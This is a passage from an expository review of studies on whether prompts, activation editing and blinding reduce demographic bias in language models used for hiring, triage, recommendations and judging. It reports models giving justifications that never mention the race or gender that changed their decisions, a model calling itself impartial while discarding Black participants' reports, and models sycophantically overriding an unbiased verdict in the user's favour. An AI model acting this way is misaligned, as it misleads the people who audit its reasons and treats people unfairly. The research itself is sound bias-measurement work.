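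A company that had tested its screening assistant with the simple prompt would have concluded that the instruction worked. With the same résumés and instructions, adding a page of text about the employer produced average gaps of up to 12 points. No instruction worked best for every model. The legal reminder left almost no racial gap in GPT-4o but a gap of 14.4 points in Mistral. The two-way ban worked best in Mistral but left a gap of nearly 11 points in Gemini. With so few résumés, differences of a few points between instructions could be chance, so the table is better evidence that the gaps exist than that one wording works better than another.

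Some gaps between groups also remained in the simple tests, though averaging over instructions hides them. With the assumption check, GPT-4o selected 86.9% of the women and 80.2% of the men for interviews.

Lower acceptance rates alone don't explain the larger gaps that appeared when company text was added. They could explain some of the difference, because models accepted most candidates under the simple prompts, and the same shift in log-odds changes a rate less when the rate is already high. With the legal reminder, Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed 78.8% of white and 79.3% of Black candidates in the simple setting, compared with 52.9% and 64.2% in the Meta setting. The second gap is about 0.47 in log-odds. In the simple setting, a shift of that size would have produced a gap of almost seven points, but the actual gap was half a point.

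Wherever realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's text caused it, but the bias was about as large after they deleted those passages, and it also appeared with text from Palantir. The anti-bias instruction may also have made the models overcorrect. It can't be the only cause, because Tamkin and colleagues had found a bias in the same direction in Claude 2.0 without any instruction. Every prompt in the hiring study contained an anti-bias instruction, so the results show how much bias remained but not whether the instruction reduced or increased it.

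### Reasons that do not mention race

Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer seemed to help at first. With the Meta text, the racial gap fell to between 0 and 4 points on average in Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (which replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test). Adding the "top 10%" rule raised it again, to 7.8 points in Claude, 7.4 in Gemini and 4.6 in GPT-4o. The improvement from reasoning therefore depended on a detail of the task unrelated to race.

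Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' written justifications, either by keyword search or by having GPT-4o review them. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which can produce a longer chain of reasoning, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's identity, but its reasoning never mentioned that identity.

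One of these résumés belonged to an IT specialist with about 20 years' experience, mostly in the military. The candidate got an interview under the name Tamika Williams, on the grounds that the "core IT skills are transferable", but was rejected under the name Todd Baker for a stated lack of experience at modern technology companies. Both explanations are plausible, so a reviewer who read only one would have no reason to object. Random variation between runs may explain some of the 63 changes, and for those changes there was no demographic reason to report. The overall gap is harder to explain that way, because random changes should favour each group about equally.

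Removing names doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In a further test, Karvonen and Marks used anonymised résumés and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory), with the pairs matched by city and roughly by academic standing. With the Meta text and the same four instructions, candidates from the historically Black colleges had an average advantage of 7.6 points in both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, and of 2 to 3 points in the two larger Gemma models. A college also signals prestige and other things, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

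### Editing the model's activations

As an alternative to prompting, Karvonen and Marks changed the vectors inside the model while it read the résumé. Language models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors, and the further a vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Their technique, affine concept editing, moves every vector to a neutral point along the directions for race and gender.

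At each layer, the researchers first computed the average vector r₊ for texts about one group and r₋ for texts about the other, using the synthetic decision questions of Tamkin and colleagues. They took the difference r₊ − r₋, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction u. The neutral point is halfway between the groups:

b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

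The edit then replaces each vector v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the extent of v along the direction u. Because u has length 1, the edited vector satisfies v′·u = v·u − (v·u − b) = b for every v. For example, if the average extent is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, then b is 2. Every edited vector then has extent 2 along u, and the part of it at right angles to u is unchanged. The researchers subtracted one such term for race and another for gender, at every token and in every layer.

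The size of this correction, v·u − b, depends on the input, unlike the constant push in the schematic model of overcorrection.

In the four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), editing reduced the average gaps to always below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, with Meta's text, with General Motors' text and the selectivity rule, and in the college test. The directions used for this came from short synthetic questions that stated race or implied it through names. They still reduced the college gap, which is the best evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college.

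The 2.5-point limit applies to averages over the four instructions. In individual combinations, the gap reached 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender, both in Gemma-3 12B. The 4.5-point gap occurred in the college test and favoured candidates from the predominantly white colleges, so editing can overcorrect too.

Editing also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. With the Meta text, Gemma's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but raising the acceptance rate for white candidates to the earlier rate for Black candidates would have brought the overall rate only to about 59%. The edit had the opposite effect in Mistral, where the overall rate fell from 39.7%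 to 32.9%, slightly below the earlier rate for white candidates.

A study of recommendations raises a more serious doubt about editing. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) asked models for ten films, books or games to suit a user's history and changed only a statement about the user, such as "The user is a woman". It measured an output shift, based on how much the two ranked lists differed, and an internal shift, based on the angle between the model's vectors in the two cases. Both measures are 0 when nothing changes. The two shifts were only weakly related. Some users got similar lists even though the model's internal vectors changed considerably, and others got very different lists when the vectors changed little.

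The researchers then suppressed the gender direction in the five layers most sensitive to gender. When recommending films, Qwen3 32B then looked fairer internally, as the internal shift fell to about an eighth of its former size. But its recommendations depended more on the user's stated gender, with the output shift more than doubling from 0.359 to 0.764. In the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, the output shift also rose, from 0.400 to 0.499 for films and from 0.381 to 0.588 for books.

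This result does not refute the hiring study. Lu and colleagues projected the gender direction out of a few layers, whereas Karvonen and Marks moved vectors to a midpoint in every layer. In early trials, Karvonen and Marks had found that simply removing the directions could leave the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. A list of ten titles also has far more ways to change than a yes or no, and a model damaged by the edit might give less stable lists regardless of gender. But the result means a deployer can't assume that a model's outputs are fair because its internal vectors were successfully changed. Companies that rent a closed model through an online interface also can't make such edits, because they don't have access to the vectors.

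### Cues that hint at identity

The college test used a single hint. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) compared hints with explicit labels on a much larger scale, though in questions about stereotypes rather than in hiring. They rewrote BBQ questions so that "an old man" became "Person A", and added that Person A has wrinkles. Other hints included celebrating Eid for a Muslim and wearing a janeu, a sacred thread, for a Brahmin. They kept only the 60 of 140 candidate hints that people consistently associated with the intended group.

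In the main test, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. It might mention two people trying to book a cab outside a supermarket and then ask which was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is "Unknown". The bias score is

bias = (share of answers other than "Unknown") × (2k − 1)

where k is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. A model that answers "Unknown" 20% of the time and gives a stereotyped answer in 70% of the remaining cases scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

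Eight open-weight models scored 0.05 on average when the question stated the group and 0.31 when it only hinted at the group. The researchers then added a "safety prompt" telling the model that it is unbiased, that it must rely on the context and not on stereotypes, and that it should answer "Unknown" if information is lacking. The average score on questions with hints fell 59%, to 0.13, but the reduction was 38% in Llama 3.1 8B and 90% in Qwen3 32B.

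The effect also varied by type of bias within a single model. With the safety prompt, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.04 on hints about gender but 0.44 on hints about caste. Qwen3 32B scored 0.00 on the caste questions with the same prompt. Someone who tested GPT-OSS-120B only for gender bias would have concluded that the prompt had solved the problem.

Five worked examples lowered the average further, to 0.06, although the score for caste was still 0.23. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the average about as much as the safety prompt did, but raised it slightly in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

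These reductions probably overstate how much the instruction "be unbiased" would help in a screening assistant. Vedula and colleagues told the models exactly what to do in uncertain cases, and a model that answers "Unknown" more often will score better on questions where that is always correct. A screening assistant has to answer yes or no for each candidate, even when there is little evidence.

### The way the question is put

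An employer can ask whether to interview a candidate or whether to reject the candidate, and the choice of question shouldn't affect how much the candidate's race matters. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tested whether bias changes with this kind of framing. They define

framing disparity = bias under positive framing − bias under negative framing

On BBQ, eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters showed about twice as much bias on average when questions asked about a bad trait as when they asked about a good one. The researchers also reversed the 70 decisions of Tamkin and colleagues so that "no" became the favourable answer, and found disparities there too. But in a benchmark of prompts that ask for stereotyped text, positively framed prompts got more harmful responses than negatively framed ones.

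An average can hide this, as Llama 3.2 3B's scores show. On a scale from −100 to 100, its bias on questions about disability was −13.3 under positive framing and 28.1 under negative framing. The average is 7.4, which looks mild. If an instruction subtracted 7.4 from both scores, the average would be zero, but the scores would be −20.7 and 20.7, still about 41 apart.

Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern with existing debiasing prompts, which reduced average bias but often left the disparity in place and sometimes widened it. Their own method prompts the model in several steps to consider the question in its opposite framing, write fairness guidelines for that case and then revise its first answer. On BBQ this reduced the bias score by 93% and the disparity by 92% on average. The result is evidence against the general claim that prompts can't remove bias. The method needs extra calls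 to the model for every query, but it derives its guidance from the query, which one fixed sentence in a system prompt can't do.

### Biases that keep their pattern

A prompt may shrink a model's biases without changing which of them are largest. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They did this using both the model's raw next-word probabilities and its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The correlation between the two sets of biases was at least 0.94 in every model.

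This correlation measures how similar the pattern of bias is before and after prompting, not how large the bias is, so a prompt that halved every bias would still give a correlation of 1. When the researchers used the multiple-choice prompt, the average size of the bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% in Llama 3 70B, but only from 29.5% to 28.2% in Falcon 40B. In both models, the occupations with the strongest stereotypes before prompting tended to have the strongest afterwards. Varying the number and content of worked examples could reduce the size of the bias, but the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above.

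Sivakumar and colleagues then tried several prompts designed to reduce bias. Each had strengths, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. Because the pattern persists, deployers can look for remaining bias where it is most likely, in the occupations about which the model was strongly biased before the instruction.

### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Most of these models are old. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. There is some evidence that newer models are less biased. In the study of hints by Vedula and colleagues, three newer closed models (Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-mini) had bias scores of 0.03 to 0.10 without any instruction, compared with 0.23 to 0.39 for the open-weight models. With the safety prompt, Claude and Gemini scored 0.02 or less in every category, but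 GPT-5-mini still scored 0.21 when the question stated a person's caste, compared with 0.08 when the question only hinted at it.

Size by itself did not reduce bias. Among the open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest bias score on hints and Mistral 7B the lowest. Anthropic found in 2023 that larger models benefit more from an instruction. The two results can both hold, because a large model may be better at following a request to avoid stereotypes and still fail to notice that a sentence about wrinkles makes the request relevant.

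Evidence from questions about money is less reassuring. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, had nine models advise Indian technology workers on salaries, raises, counter-offers and freelance prices. The 39,150 prompts varied one fact at a time among 87 identities, covering caste, religion, region, gender, disability and urban or rural location. For two answers S_a and S_b to otherwise identical prompts, the gap is

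gap = |S_a − S_b| / [(S_a + S_b)/2] × 100%

so that recommended salaries of 10 and 12 lakh rupees (a lakh is 100,000) differ by about 18%. The system prompts specified only the format of the answer, so these results show what an impartiality instruction would have to correct.

The average gap was 20.2%. It was 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19.0% for GPT-5.4 and 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. The gap also depended on the language, so results in English alone would have been misleading for some models. DeepSeek V3.2's average gap rose from 26.7% in English to 38.7% in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common online, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 14.3% in English to 9.3% in Hinglish.

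Nair and colleagues measured how consistently the same groups lose, separately from the size of the gaps. They used Kendall's W, which is 0 when the ranking of groups changes at random from one prompt to the next and 1 when it is always the same. Claude Opus 4.7 had fairly small gaps but the most consistent ranking, with a W of 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish. Sarvam and DeepSeek had much larger gaps and the least consistent rankings. Some of their variation may therefore be a general sensitivity to small changes in the text, which an instruction to ignore caste or religion would not necessarily reduce.

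The favoured groups also differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended more for Jains and less for Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Opus 4.7, from the same company, treated the religions almost alike. Kimi K2.5 favoured non-binary people and disfavoured men, whereas Haiku favoured men and disfavoured women and non-binary people. An instruction that raised recommendations for women by the same amount in every model might reduce Haiku's bias but create one in a model that had none. A deployer who switches models and keeps the old system prompt would need to measure the biases again.

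## Telling a model to ignore something it has read

### The task inside the instruction

A résumé-screening assistant told to "ignore the candidate's race and gender" will still have processed both facts, along with the rest of the résumé, by the time it answers. To comply, it has to work out what it would have answered if the résumé had not contained them, and then give that answer. The instruction doesn't specify what that answer would be.

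People also struggle to ignore what they know. In research on hindsight bias, people who know a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it, even when researchers ask them to correct for this. But they can do it to some extent. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and had them play as if they had not seen it. The players accurately imitated broad features of real play, such as the number of guesses it took.

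A researcher can find out what a model would have answered without certain facts by deleting them from the prompt and running the model again. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used this method to measure how closely a model told to ignore facts matches one that never saw them. They started from the 70 decision questions of Tamkin and colleagues but had to rebuild them. In 91% of the sets of prompts that should have differed only in race, the wording also differed in other ways. For example, a 60-year-old military recruit was described as "elderly" when she was white and "young" when she was Hispanic. In two of the questions, "yes" was the bad outcome for the person. Some of the discrimination that Tamkin and colleagues measured may therefore come from flaws in the prompts.

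Christian and Mazor kept 65 scenarios and turned each into a template. They filled in every combination of two genders and four races, which gave 520 otherwise identical prompts. Another 65 blinded prompts omitted race and gender and used "they" for the person. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced both.

### Distance from the blinded answer

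For each prompt, the researchers recorded the log-odds of a yes. Their measure of error is

distance = average of |log-odds with race and gender stated − log-odds for the blinded version|

in units called logits. A model that ignored race and gender perfectly would score 0. The table gives the distance with no instruction, with three one-sentence instructions, and with a longer procedure called "remove in context".

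| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Remove in context | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and the wording that described the task most exactly had the worst result. If the blinded chance of a yes is 0.50, a shift of 1.34 logits moves it to 0.79 or 0.21, and a shift of 5.46 moves it above 0.99 or below 0.01. However, the distances do not measure how many decisions changed, since a model that goes from 9 logits to 4 still answers yes.

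"Remove in context" gave the models as much help as a prompt can. The user showed the model the full scenario and asked for a version without race or gender, and the researchers supplied a correct redaction as the model's reply. The user then told the model to imagine never having seen the original and to answer only the redacted scenario. The models still answered very differently from copies that had seen only the redacted scenario. The original was still in the context, where attention could draw on it. Any added text can also shift the log-odds, so the rewriting exercise and the three short instructions may have affected the answers by themselves. Part of the extra distance may therefore have nothing to do with race or gender.

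### How group bias can shrink while single answers get worse

Christian and Mazor also used regression to estimate how much each race and gender raised or lowered the answers on average. By this measure, the instructions reduced most of the biases. Both models still favoured Black people under all three short instructions, and Qwen's bias towards women grew slightly under two of them. With "remove in context", the researchers could no longer detect any bias by race or gender.

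The two measures can disagree because, as in the schematic log-odds model, a shift that applies to everyone leaves the gap between groups unchanged. Suppose the blinded answer to a loan application is 1.0 logit:

| | Man | Woman | Gap between them | Average distance from blinded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| With instruction | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

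The instruction has removed four fifths of the gender gap, but both answers are now much too favourable. Something similar happened in the experiment. Under "ignore", both models answered yes more readily than their blinded copies. Under "decide as if you didn't know", they became much more likely to answer yes, especially where the blinded copy would have answered no. A bank that compared only approval rates for men and women would count this as an improvement, even though it would be approving loans that the same model would have refused if it hadn't been told who was applying.

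Averages over scenarios can also hide cases where an instruction reverses a bias. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants of all four races by an average of 0.67 logits. When asked to decide as if it didn't know, it favoured women by 1.95. If a woman's chance of a yes were 0.50 in both cases, a man's would fall from 0.66 to 0.12. Qwen also overcorrected here, but in the opposite direction. It favoured women by 0.22 logits without an instruction and men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate. With 65 scenarios and several instructions, a few reversals could arise by chance, so these results show that reversals can happen but not how common they are.

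### Asking a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor's remedy was to give each model a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its reply, so the model can get a real answer instead of imagining one. The copy sees only what the first model sends. If the first model leaves out race and gender, they cannot affect the copy's answer.

The models had to decide for themselves when to use the tool, and the wording of the instruction made a large difference.

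| Instruction | Qwen: use of tool | GPT-4.1: use of tool | Qwen: calls with gendered pronouns | GPT-4.1: calls with gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | – | – |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | 0% | – | – |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% | 78% | 33% |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 8% | 35% | 65% | 18% |

"Do not discriminate", probably the wording a deployer would try first, almost never led to a call to the copy. Under the other two instructions, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright in its calls, but it often revealed the gender by using "he" or "she". Under "ignore", it made a call without gendered pronouns in only about 16% of cases (24% × 67%). Qwen sometimes stated the race or gender as well. Some calls left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

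To find out what a correct call would achieve, the researchers wrote the redacted prompts themselves and gave the model its blinded copy's answer. If the copy says yes with probability p₀, the final probability of a yes is

p = p₀ × P(yes | copy said yes) + (1 − p₀) × P(yes | copy said no)

A model that always adopts the copy's answer has p = p₀, the blinded result. If p₀ is 0.70 and the model adopts the copy's answer 90% of the time, whichever answer the copy gives, p is 0.66. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. Under each of the three short instructions, the results were closer to the blinded answer than with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

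The success therefore depends on someone else redacting the résumé. An employer that can remove names and pronouns with ordinary software has little need for the tool, since it can send the redacted version from the start and pay for one call instead of two. The tool is more useful when the biasing fact has already come up in a conversation and the deployer can't remove it.

### Taking the user's side

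One such fact is who the user is. Language models tend towards sycophancy, which includes siding with the user regardless of the merits. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, an inheritance or a roommate's dirty dishes. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts, labelled as "my side" and "their side", and asked the model whom it would side with. The researchers swapped the labels and the order of the accounts, which made 240 prompts. Their measure is

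sycophancy = log-odds of siding with A when the user is A − log-odds of siding with A when the user is B

and a model that judged only the accounts would score 0.

Qwen's bias towards the user averaged 16.10 logits, and it favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1's bias averaged 9.34, and it favoured the other party in a minority of disputes. Instructions barely affected Qwen, whose average stayed above 11. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced its bias without removing it. "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor" reversed the bias to an average of −5.94, putting the user at a disadvantage for being the one who asked. This is stronger evidence of overcorrection than the scholarship scenario because it is an average over all 60 disputes.

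For the blinded copy, the researchers relabelled the parties with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Using the copy's verdict reduced sycophancy far more than any instruction did, but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 adopted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. For Qwen, the rates were 94% and 89%. The models rarely used the copy effectively on their own. Qwen hardly ever called it in these disputes, and GPT-4.1 called it most when it had no instruction to be fair, often sending it too little information.

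Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had an unbiased verdict and overrode it in the user's favour. But the results can be explained without assuming the models did this knowingly. GPT-4.1 also rejected 17% of the verdicts that favoured the user, so much of the overriding had some other cause. A model that weighs the copy's verdict and everything else in its context, including the label "my side", would produce the same difference without any intention. The method does leave a record, so a deployer can read the prompt sent to the copy and the verdict it returned, and see each case in which the final answer differs.

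### Discarding the person along with the attribute

Newer evidence suggests that telling a model to "treat this as irrelevant" can have a different kind of unintended effect. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a guessing game with a known correct solution. The game has two urns, one with mostly red chips and one with mostly blue. Another participant draws a chip from one urn and reports its colour, truthfully 80% of the time, though the model isn't given this figure. The model must estimate how reliable the report is and then judge which urn the chip came from. Only the description of the participant changes, for example from "a white male professor" to "a Black male professor".

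If a share p of the red urn's chips are red and the same share of the blue urn's are blue, a report of "red" from someone of reliability q should change the log-odds of the red urn by

ln{[(1 − p) + q(2p − 1)] / [p − q(2p − 1)]}

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the log-odds increase by 0.49, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62. At q = 0.5 the increase is 0, so the report has no effect if the model's stated reliability is exactly one half.

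When set to reason at length, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, discarded the reports of 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. In the remaining cases it trusted Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. An audit that excluded the discarded reports as non-answers would therefore have found a small bias in favour of Black participants. The model described its choices as impartial. For a Black professor, it wrote that it did not adjust for race, gender or profession, had no independent information about honesty, and therefore chose 0.5.

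The researchers then told the model to "treat the participant's description as irrelevant to their reliability" and to assess the person like any other participant. The model discarded between 63% and 93% of the reports from every group, including participants with no description. This made its treatment of the groups more alike in one sense, but mainly because it discarded most reports. A milder warning that reports are not always accurate also backfired. With Luna set to reason briefly, the warning raised the discard rate from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants.

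Not every model has this problem; Anthropic's Opus 5 never discarded a report in 1,320 sessions. Feedback also worked where instructions had failed. When the game ran for twelve rounds, with a score for accuracy and the true colour revealed after each round, the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records fell below 0.02 in four of five model configurations. This remedy requires the truth to come out quickly, which rarely happens in hiring.

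### One fairness prompt in five triage models

The same instruction can also have opposite effects on different models. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale. They built 9,346 pairs of short case descriptions from real hospital records. The descriptions in each pair had the same complaint, vital signs and medication but a different gender and first name. The fairness prompt told the model to use only clinical signs of severity and not to let age, gender, race or name influence it. In a separate blinded condition, software removed the name, age and gender.

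The ratio in the table is the number of flips in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did. A ratio of 1 means flips harmed the woman as often as the man.

| Model | Flip rate, plain prompt | Flip rate, fairness prompt | Flip rate, blinded | Ratio, plain prompt | Ratio, fairness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.10 |
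| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Gemini's parity gap (the difference between the shares of women and men it put in the two most urgent levels) fell from 0.021 to 0.006, with no loss of accuracy. But its flip rate did not change, so the flips had only become more balanced between women and men. The prompt hardly changed the results for DeepSeek, which had the strongest bias against women.

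In GPT-4.1 Nano, the bias reversed direction, but women did not benefit. Based on the flip rates and ratios, the woman came off worse in about 17% of pairs, up from about 5%, and the man came off worse in about 21%, also up from about 5%.

Young and Matthews suggest that the fairness prompt may destabilise some models by drawing attention to demographic facts. The blinded results are a reason for caution about that explanation. With name, age, gender and pronouns removed, the two versions of a case should be identical, as they are in the example Young and Matthews print. Any flips between them must then be random variation between runs, unless the software missed a clue. If so, the flips of roughly 12% in DeepSeek and Mistral under the plain prompt are no more than chance would produce, and Nemotron is so unstable that we can learn almost nothing about gender from its flip rate. The researchers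 measured repeat-run variation directly only in Gemini, where 2 of 499 repeated cases changed. So the jumps to 34.3% and 38.1% might reflect greater sensitivity to gender, or the prompt might have made the models less stable in general.

The ratios are better evidence, because random flips should harm women and men equally often. DeepSeek's 2.15 and GPT-4.1 Nano's 0.80 are both too far from 1 to be chance. DeepSeek has a bias against women that the instruction failed to reduce, and GPT-4.1 Nano has a bias against men that was absent, or too small to detect, before the instruction.

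### Recommendations that overshoot

Overcorrection is easier to see when the output is text. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) asked three small open-weight models to recommend jobs to 300 users of a job service and news to 300 users of a news service, based on each user's history. The neutral prompt called the person "this user". Other versions used "her", "him" or "them", or a role that suggests an age, such as "a senior citizen". The researchers compared the plain request with three fairness prompts. One told the model to act as an unbiased recommender, another told it to reflect on possible biases and be fair to every group, and the third named the attribute on which to be fair.

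One of their measures takes the overlap between a group's list and the neutral list,

overlap = number of items in both lists / number of different items in the two lists together,

averages it over users, and then calculates the standard deviation across groups. A score of 0 means that every group's lists differ from the neutral ones to the same degree. The best result was for job recommendations by age in Llama 3.1 8B, where the instruction to reflect on biases lowered the score from 0.208 to 0.054, an improvement of 74%. For job recommendations by gender in Gemma 2 9B, all three fairness prompts made matters worse, raising the score from 0.026 to between 0.071 and 0.080.

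A low score can also mislead, because groups count as fairly treated even when all their lists have changed almost completely. For news recommendations by age, scores were close to 0 because every age group's list had almost nothing in common with the neutral one.

The prompt that named the attribute had the most visible side effect. When it called for gender-fair news recommendations and referred to the user as "her", the model recommended many more stories about women's achievements and women's sport. Lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. The user's reading history had not changed, so the instruction had increased the pronoun's influence. The general request to reflect on bias, which did not mention gender, produced the most neutral lists. Naming an attribute makes an instruction more specific but also repeats the attribute in the text.

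### Clues that survive blinding

Blinding avoids these problems only if it removes the information and not just the label. College names can signal race in anonymised résumés, as the hiring tests showed, and other ordinary details signal it much more strongly. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. None included a name. They asked models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender and scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of a group's members that the model identifies with the share of its guesses for that group that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Across the models, F1 ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

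The 18 models also treated the variants differently when scoring or comparing candidates, and tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for a short explanation first did not reliably reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as a Malay percussion ensemble or baking as a hobby, so ethnicity and gender would usually be harder to infer from real résumés. They also treated all these details as irrelevant to the job. That is true of the vacancies they used, since they excluded any with a language requirement, but an employer with Tamil-speaking customers has a good reason to want to know who speaks Tamil.

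The languages listed on the résumés carried nearly all the information about ethnicity. After the other details had been removed, deleting the languages reduced Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for ethnicity to 0.130. An employer could therefore hide ethnicity quite well in this set of résumés by removing one line, but would lose information about a skill.

Removing names can also come too late, after a model has already used them. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, each combined with 40 names. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A simple statistical classifier that looked only at which words occurred could still reliably distinguish résumés written for male names from those written for female names, because the models had chosen slightly differently between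 neutral words with the same meaning. Traces distinguishing Turkish from German names were much weaker. The profiles themselves contained no gender, so the model that wrote the résumés must have introduced the difference after seeing the name. A company that uses one model to summarise applications and another to score them would therefore have to remove names before the first model reads the applications, since removing them between the two steps leaves these traces in place. The study did not test whether a screening model acts on such traces.

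### Facts that ought to count

Sometimes the decision needs the hidden fact. The blinding software in the triage study removed the patient's age, which matters clinically, and all five models then agreed less with the urgency levels that hospital staff had assigned. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini fell slightly, from 0.598 to 0.584, and DeepSeek fell further, from 0.535 to 0.446. The study's fairness prompt also listed age among the things to ignore, so a model that followed it would be deciding without the same information.

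Group membership can also be relevant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, give the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which historically applied only to men. A model that treats the sexes identically when asked about it will get the facts wrong. The researchers tested ten models on four sets of questions, half of which call for equal treatment and half for recognising a difference. In one method, the model answered again after an instruction such as "Remove bias from your answer". In another, it first classified the case as one where group membership should or should not matter, and then answered.

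The two-step method recognised relevant differences better than every alternative in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But that score counts only the questions where a difference matters, so a model can do well by treating differences as relevant in nearly every case, as several did. Llama 3 8B classified at least 98.9% of the cases in every set as ones where group membership should matter, when the correct share was half. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 96.7% of cases in one set and 10.6% in another. On two of the four sets, supplying the correct classification barely improved the final answers.

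Which answers count as correct is open to dispute. One question is whether there should be an effort to raise the share of Black Americans among college teachers, and the answer key counts "no effort is needed for either group" as wrong. Many people would choose that answer on principle. Before a deployer hides a fact from a model or tells the model to ignore it, someone has to decide whether the fact is relevant to the decision, and people who want fair treatment disagree about that in cases like this one.

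## Instructions to be an impartial judge

An employer may ask a model which of two finalists is better instead of having each assessed separately. Developers also use models as judges to rank chatbots, choose training data and grade answers, including political ones. The order in which the options appear is plainly irrelevant to any such comparison. If a judge prefers whichever candidate comes first, swapping the order reverses its verdict, and one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Researchers can therefore measure this position bias without knowing which candidate is better.

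### The 2023 prompt and its results

Many judge prompts are based on one in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023). It instructs the model to "act as an impartial judge", avoid position biases, ignore the length of the answers and the names of the assistants, and be as objective as possible. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, then had three models compare the two answers in both orders. They also tried a shorter prompt without the warning about position or the request to explain before deciding.

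| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Same verdict, shorter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 62.5% |

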